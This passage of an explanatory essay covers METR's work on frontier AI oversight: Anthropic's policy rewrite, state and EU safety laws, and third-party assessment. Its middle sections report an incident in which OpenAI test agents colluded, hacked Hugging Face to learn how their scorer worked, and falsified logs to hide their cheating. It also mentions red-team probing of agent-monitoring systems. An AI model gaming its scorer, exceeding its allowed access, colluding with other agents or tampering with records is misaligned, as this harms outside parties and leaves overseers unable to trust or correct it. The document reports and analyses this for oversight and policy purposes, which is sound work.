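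| Public | The company explains that the danger is immediate | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, with redactions |

Version 3 is stricter about the board's role than METR, which only wanted the company to inform the board. Anthropic also requires approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The regular Risk Reports are also an improvement on the escape clause, under which the public might hear nothing until an emergency.

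The biggest loss is in the first row. The escape clause requires a company to stop unless it can justify continuing, whereas version 3 lets Anthropic continue unless special conditions apply. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower to weaker ones that it might raise. Anthropic also dropped the commitment before anything had forced it to invoke such a clause. It wrote that the situation in which pausing would make the world less safe "has not yet arisen".

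Warnings under Version 3 would also be less noticeable. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. But the acknowledgment would appear in a long report published several times a year, and Williams and Freund doubt that it would cause nearly as much alarm as an actual pause. The extra duties about regulation apply only after Anthropic itself decides that the risk across the industry is high.

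In fairness to Anthropic, the escape clause has a flaw that METR doesn't seem to have foreseen in 2023. It requires a company to declare that the danger is immediate and not hypothetical. A company with ambiguous test results can't honestly say that, or that its models are safe. Painter treated ambiguous results and pressure from competitors as separate problems, but together they make the clause very hard to use.

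Williams and Freund also defend the rewrite as more honest. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and argue that it's better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that nobody will honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger huge costs. Holden Karnofsky, who, like Painter, had helped word METR's 2023 proposal, led the development of version 3. Williams and Freund were rather negative about it at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards.

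They still have many concerns. Dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may weaken them without adding any new reports. Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It also mostly judges its own progress, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

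The honesty argument is a good reason to tell people that the promise has changed, but it doesn't justify having let them believe in a firmer promise for two years. Painter had made a similar argument when he praised Google. Some of the people who believed in the firmer promise have understandably lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. If Anthropic is right that no company can solve this alone, the argument for regulation becomes much stronger, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to push for it than it should, given its own reasoning.

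### From company policies to law

Painter wants company policies to show governments what rules are possible, without limiting how strict the rules can be. METR's formal advice is more specific. In March 2025 it recommended that the White House prepare several measures in case they became necessary. These included mandatory reporting of training runs and deployments and outside oversight of companies' safety plans, both above a certain scale, as well as stronger security for models above a certain level of capability. The last measure is close to a legally binding if-then commitment.

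In June 2025 METR also published a note on what companies should disclose about risks from their models. METR called it preliminary and below its usual publication standard. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, METR recognised that disclosure rules might discourage companies from looking for risks or expose competitive information, and suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

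Painter doesn't seem to have published his own assessment of the laws that followed. METR's staff have written a guide to them, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, which Kodama and Chen (2026) started as a reference for people working at AI companies. The table uses METR's July 2026 update (METR, 2026).

| | Start date | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Companies disclose how far outsiders took part |
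| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit |
| EU code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators for most new models |

New York and Illinois have followed California in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The laws mostly apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts the thirty-person startups Painter worried about. California also requires large developers to summarize, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They send the summary to a state office, much as METR suggested for sensitive information.

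The state laws leave the most important choice, how strict the standards should be, to the companies. As METR describes them, none sets a capability at which a developer must stop or a level of security it must reach. A company must follow the security practices it describes, but it can choose a low standard. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the state laws don't automatically make its responsible scaling policy binding.

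The EU code comes closer to METR's proposals. Developers who sign it must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and justify that decision to the European AI Office before putting the model on the market. They must at least protect their models against insiders and non-state outside attackers. They should also give evaluators enough computing power and access, and the code recommends allowing at least twenty business days for evaluation before release. This could help with METR's worry that companies will avoid looking for risks. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

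Of the state laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and must explain any serious departure from the developer's framework. But METR points out that this is an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the company wrote its framework, followed it and published the required reports, and doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe.

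## Third-party assessment, the Hugging Face incident and AI research automation

Painter wants outsiders to examine what a company's models can do and what they have already done, which is harder than checking its procedures, as Illinois's auditors will. In his February 2025 talk, he mainly wanted more experts to check whether companies' tests showed the limits of their models. By 30 September 2026, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, he was also asking about events inside the companies. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that he called for more public disclosure about incidents and about what frontier models can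 do.

In January 2025, METR argued that testing models just before public release does not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous earlier. A company may use a new model internally long before selling it. In its 2026 progress report, METR called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" than checking one model at release, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

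METR also reviews what companies write about their own risks. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted draft. METR was pleased with the process but admitted that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. This kind of assessment therefore works best on companies that are already fairly honest.

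### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on a very large number of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from each other.

ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. These impossible tasks were included by accident, because such tasks are hard to check. Agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave each other messages.

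Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, data and code for developers. His figures match those in METR's own investigation, except that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents.

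The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored their tests, and they attacked Hugging Face for clues about how that program worked. Painter called the hack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". He said the agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in because it would help the group. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others.

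The agents didn't need to do any of this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, when in fact OpenAI was running no such check.

The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a safety check at release would have missed it. This is probably the best evidence so far for METR's view that outsiders should assess companies and not just products.

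### What six days of investigation could establish

OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the number of agent transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

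The extra days mattered a lot. On their first two visits, the investigators thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers.

The table gives their answers to four of the questions they investigated.

| Question | Finding | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which models attacked? | About 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model | A few agents may have run on other models |
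| Did the agents work together? | Yes, with hundreds of them sharing large projects | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Why did they attack? | Mostly to learn how the scorer worked | The AI systems that summarised the transcripts may have been too charitable |
| Did they hide their actions? | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records, all of them small tests | More skilful tampering could have escaped notice |

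The finding about motive illustrates what outsiders can add. The Decoder had earlier described the goal as stealing test solutions. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that stealing solutions mattered less to the agents than understanding the scorer, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

But the investigation left out much of what people would need to know to prevent another incident. The day before the two sides agreed on its scope, METR had published a list of questions for such an investigation to answer. OpenAI's version omitted several of them, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. The period they covered ended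 on 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents kept compromising its own systems after that date. They couldn't run the prototype themselves because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

One objection is that three people are too few for this job. Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

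Wijk and colleagues replied that without AI, an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They are surely right, but a bigger team could have checked more of the results by hand, and more time would have helped even a small team.

### Who controls the access

Fortune (2026) reported that METR and Redwood's analysis was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own account was 37. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's version, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR's private report to the company had included more than 100. METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, and said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those METR pointed out.

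A company that dislikes an assessment can also decline to invite the assessors again. Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about this in a footnote, writing that METR depends on good relationships with companies, that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and editing. They said they still stood by their conclusions. The disclosure makes them more believable, but it also confirms what a sceptic would have guessed, that concern for these relationships affected how the assessment was written.

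METR has a better answer to concerns about money. Its standard policy is not to accept payment from companies for independent assessments, and it took none from OpenAI. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little need for company fees. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models during the investigation, worth roughly $400,000, and METR says it also uses free access from AI companies for its ordinary research and engineering. It could presumably buy access to public models itself, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or a company's internal records.

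Companies have some legitimate reasons to limit what METR sees. An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

One solution is to take the decision away from the companies. Common Dreams reported on a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident and bring in experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate plane crashes without the airline's permission. This would fix the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, though the new body would need some of the few people who understand AI agents.

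### What the witnesses asked of Congress

The day before the Senate hearing, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, thought there was growing agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Kim also worried that many incidents never become public. Painter's request for disclosure addresses that worry, since METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had admitted to it and invited METR in.

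Other witnesses wanted stronger measures. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. LaCasse also reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety research. Paul Ohm, a law professor, recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless.

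Disclosure is a modest request by comparison. It would give the public more information, but a company could disclose an incident fully and still carry on as before. Hobbhahn's proposal would address the problem of access, because a company couldn't end an inspection that the law requires.

### Why AI research automation is a different kind of threshold

In 2023, one of METR's main examples of a dangerous capability was autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. By 2025, Painter's main example was AI R&D automation, which RE-Bench was built to measure. In March 2025, METR told the White House that AI systems improving AI research could create a destabilising feedback loop.

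Painter doesn't seem to have published a detailed comparison of the two thresholds. A good reason to put AI R&D automation first is that it makes every other capability harder to bound, because it affects how soon all the dangerous capabilities arrive. By contrast, a company that tests whether a model can copy itself learns little about the model's abilities in biology.

Suppose a company shows that its best model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and plans to test again in six months. If AI has doubled the pace of research, the company's models will have improved by then as much as they used to in a year. The result goes out of date twice as fast, and so does every other inability argument the company relies on. The company also has half as long to get its safeguards ready, and AI may not speed up security work by the same amount.

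AI R&D automation is very hard to measure. A company might be improving its models faster because of AI, or because it has hired more people and bought more chips, and usage figures don't show which. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That increase doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

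Painter discussed the wider measurement problem on American Compass's podcast in April 2026. According to the episode's summary, which is not in his words, benchmarks offer only snapshots and reveal little about how much autonomy models can sustain over time. METR's best-known attempt to address this is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators can track this number across models to estimate when they will reach a threshold, whereas a pass-or-fail test may give no warning. The method still needs tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

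### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had doubted Anthropic's account of this risk for some time. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research well before it could do all of it.

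Six months later, METR estimated that something like this was happening at Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review the same day, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

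The estimate covers only tasks with clear criteria for success. Progress on vaguer work, like deciding which research is worth doing, could be slower.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Its statement is compatible with METR's estimate, since models can improve twice as fast on some tasks without doubling the overall pace of AI progress. But Anthropic was more cautious than METR about how much had already happened. Under version 3 of its policy, meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause.

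METR's ties to Anthropic are a fair reason for suspicion. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had earlier worked with Painter on METR's own proposal. METR is also now judging risk reports written under a policy that its president commented on in advance. METR's refusal of company money doesn't answer this objection, because people can go easy on their friends without being paid to.

METR's record is a better answer. It publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, after one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, METR reported several new weaknesses. In October it reported on similar testing at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood employee found, among other things, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns by trial and error) when the testing began.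 OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. These findings suggest that METR isn't trying to please the companies it assesses, though it might have been even harsher with companies it had no ties to.

The redactions are more troubling. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their AI research. This may well be true, and would be a good safety reason to withhold the evidence, but the public then has to take METR's word for the estimate. A second assessor with the same access and no connection to either organisation could check it without publishing anything sensitive.
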